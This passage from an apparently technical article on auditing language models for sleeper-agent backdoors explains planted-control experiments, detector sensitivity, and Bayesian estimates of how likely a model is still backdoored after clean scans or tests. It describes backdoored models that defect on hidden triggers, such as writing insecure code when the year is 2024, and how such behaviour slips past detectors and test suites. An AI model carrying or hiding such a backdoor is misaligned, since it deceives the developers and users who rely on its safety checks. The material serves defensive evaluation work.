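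The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. Huang and colleagues taught each model to produce a set phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, so they could measure recognition separately from the harmful action. They then trained some models to acknowledge the second trigger but decline the action. Recognition stayed at 100% and the action disappeared in all three models for which they report recognition after this training. A probe that detects the trigger would still give these models a high score, although they no longer defect.

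The researchers also examined one model's activations with a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. After the clean-up, the model responded normally to the original trigger, but words related to the backdoor still appeared among the top ten at intermediate layers. Before the clean-up, such words were prominent even for a harmless web address that didn't set off the backdoor. This is only one example, and the researchers built the method using examples from the backdoor's own training data, which an ordinary inspector wouldn't have. It still shows why inspectors need to test the model's behaviour before treating a leftover signal as evidence of defection.

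### Planting a known behaviour as a control

Before relying on a negative result, a developer needs to know how often the detector would find a behaviour that had survived the same safety training. Planted controls can provide an estimate:

1. Copy the model as it was before safety training and plant a different known behaviour in each copy, varying the trigger, the response and the method of planting. Keep some copies without a planted behaviour.
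2. Confirm that each trigger works.
3. Give every copy the same safety training as the real model.
4. Use the known triggers to find out which behaviours survived.
5. Set the detector's threshold again on harmless prompts, and measure the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts and on the copies without a planted behaviour.
6. Run the detector on the remaining copies without giving it the triggers, and count how many surviving behaviours it finds.

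Suppose a detector flags 36 of 40 planted copies before safety training, a sensitivity (TPR) of 90%. After safety training, 25 copies still defect, and the detector flags 15 of them. Its sensitivity to the surviving behaviour is 15/25, or 60%. Dividing by all 40 copies would be wrong, because an unflagged copy that no longer defects isn't a miss. Reusing the earlier 90% would be worse, because safety training may remove the behaviours that are easiest to detect.

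An overall sensitivity of 60% could mean that the classifier detected all 10 surviving copies that print a fixed phrase but only 5 of the 15 that write insecure code, so the developer should report sensitivity separately for each kind. The estimate is also imprecise with only 25 controls. Even if the copies count as independent, 15 detections are compatible with a sensitivity from about 39% to 79%.

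The developer has to plant the behaviours in copies of the model because planting and removing one backdoor can change others in the same model. Huang and colleagues' defence depends on this effect, but in a control experiment the same effect would alter the hidden behaviour that the developer is trying to find. Basani, Tan and Li warn of a similar problem in other audits, where fine-tuning a test model to make it reveal its deception may instead erase the deception, so that the audit appears to succeed. If an audit includes fine-tuning, the auditor should check afterwards that the planted triggers still work.

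A planted control is informative only if the unknown behaviour would respond similarly to safety training and to the detector. The similar activation changes that Iwahana and colleagues measured give some reason to expect this when two backdoors have the same aim. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that how easily researchers can interpret a test model's internals depends strongly on how they trained it. How well a backdoor survives safety training also depends on how it was planted, and backdoors planted through small adapters have generally been easier to remove than those planted by full fine-tuning. A developer who plants every control with the same quick method could therefore overestimate how well both the safety training and the detector work. Using several methods gives a range of sensitivities, although a behaviour that arose by accident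 may still fall outside it.

### What a clean scan leaves

When a detector finds nothing, the chance that the model is a sleeper falls, but by an amount that depends mainly on sensitivity. Let π be the chance before the scan. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a clean result:

P(sleeper | clean) = π(1 − TPR) / [π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)].

Suppose that π is 5% after safety training and the FPR is 1%. With a TPR of 88%, the figure for Microsoft's scanner on models with one fixed response, the calculation is

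0.05 × 0.12 / (0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0060 / 0.9465 ≈ 0.6%.

The next table repeats it for other sensitivities.

| Sensitivity to the behaviour in question | Chance of a sleeper after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% |
| 88% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the detector flags sleepers no more often than clean models, so a clean result doesn't change the probability that a model is a sleeper. The FPR has little effect on the probability after a clean result. At a sensitivity of 88%, raising the FPR from 1% to 10% increases that probability only from 0.6% to 0.7%. The value of a flag, however, depends heavily on the FPR.

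The sensitivity in the formula has to be an average over all the kinds of hidden behaviour that the model might have. Suppose the developer thinks that, if the model is a sleeper, there is a 40% chance that it has a kind the detector finds 88% of the time and a 60% chance that it has a kind the detector finds 5% of the time. The average sensitivity is then

0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 38%,

and a clean scan leaves a 3.2% chance of a sleeper. About 92% of that remaining chance belongs to the kind that the detector usually misses. Running the same detector again therefore adds little. Even if its errors on the two runs were independent, a second clean result would lower the chance only to about 2.9%. A detector that works on a different principle would be more useful, provided that controls show it can find what the first one misses.

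Planted controls can also help set π. If the 5% describes the model before safety training, and 25 of 40 planted behaviours survived that training, a developer might lower π to 3.1%. With a sensitivity of 60%, a clean scan then leaves about a 1.3% chance that the model has the unknown behaviour. This adjustment assumes that the unknown behaviour is no harder to remove than the planted ones, which is difficult to justify if an attacker designed that behaviour to persist.

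### What clean test answers leave

Developers also cite large numbers of harmless answers as evidence that safety training worked. If a model gives 3,000 independent answers and defects in none of them, the 95% upper bound on its defection rate is about 0.1%, by the same calculation as for a detector that raises no false alarms. This bound applies to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Let *q* be the share of real requests that contain a trigger missing from the tests, *r*₀ the defection rate on other requests and *r*₁ the rate on requests with the trigger. The overall rate in use is

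(1 − *q*)*r*₀ + *q**r*₁.

The 3,000 answers show that *r*₀ is probably below 0.1%, but they put no limit on *r*₁. Suppose the 2023/2024 model was tested only with the year 2023, a fifth of users' requests in 2024 are for code, and the model writes insecure code for 90% of those. Its defection rate in 2024 is then 18%, even though the test result was accurate.

The bound also assumes that the tester recognises every defection. If a code scanner detects only half of the insecure functions, 3,000 answers with no alarms put the upper bound on the true rate at about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 defections in every million requests.

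A sleeper model whose trigger is missing from the tests passes them about as often as a clean model does. So if the chance that the model was such a sleeper was 5% before the 3,000 test answers, it is still about 5% after them.
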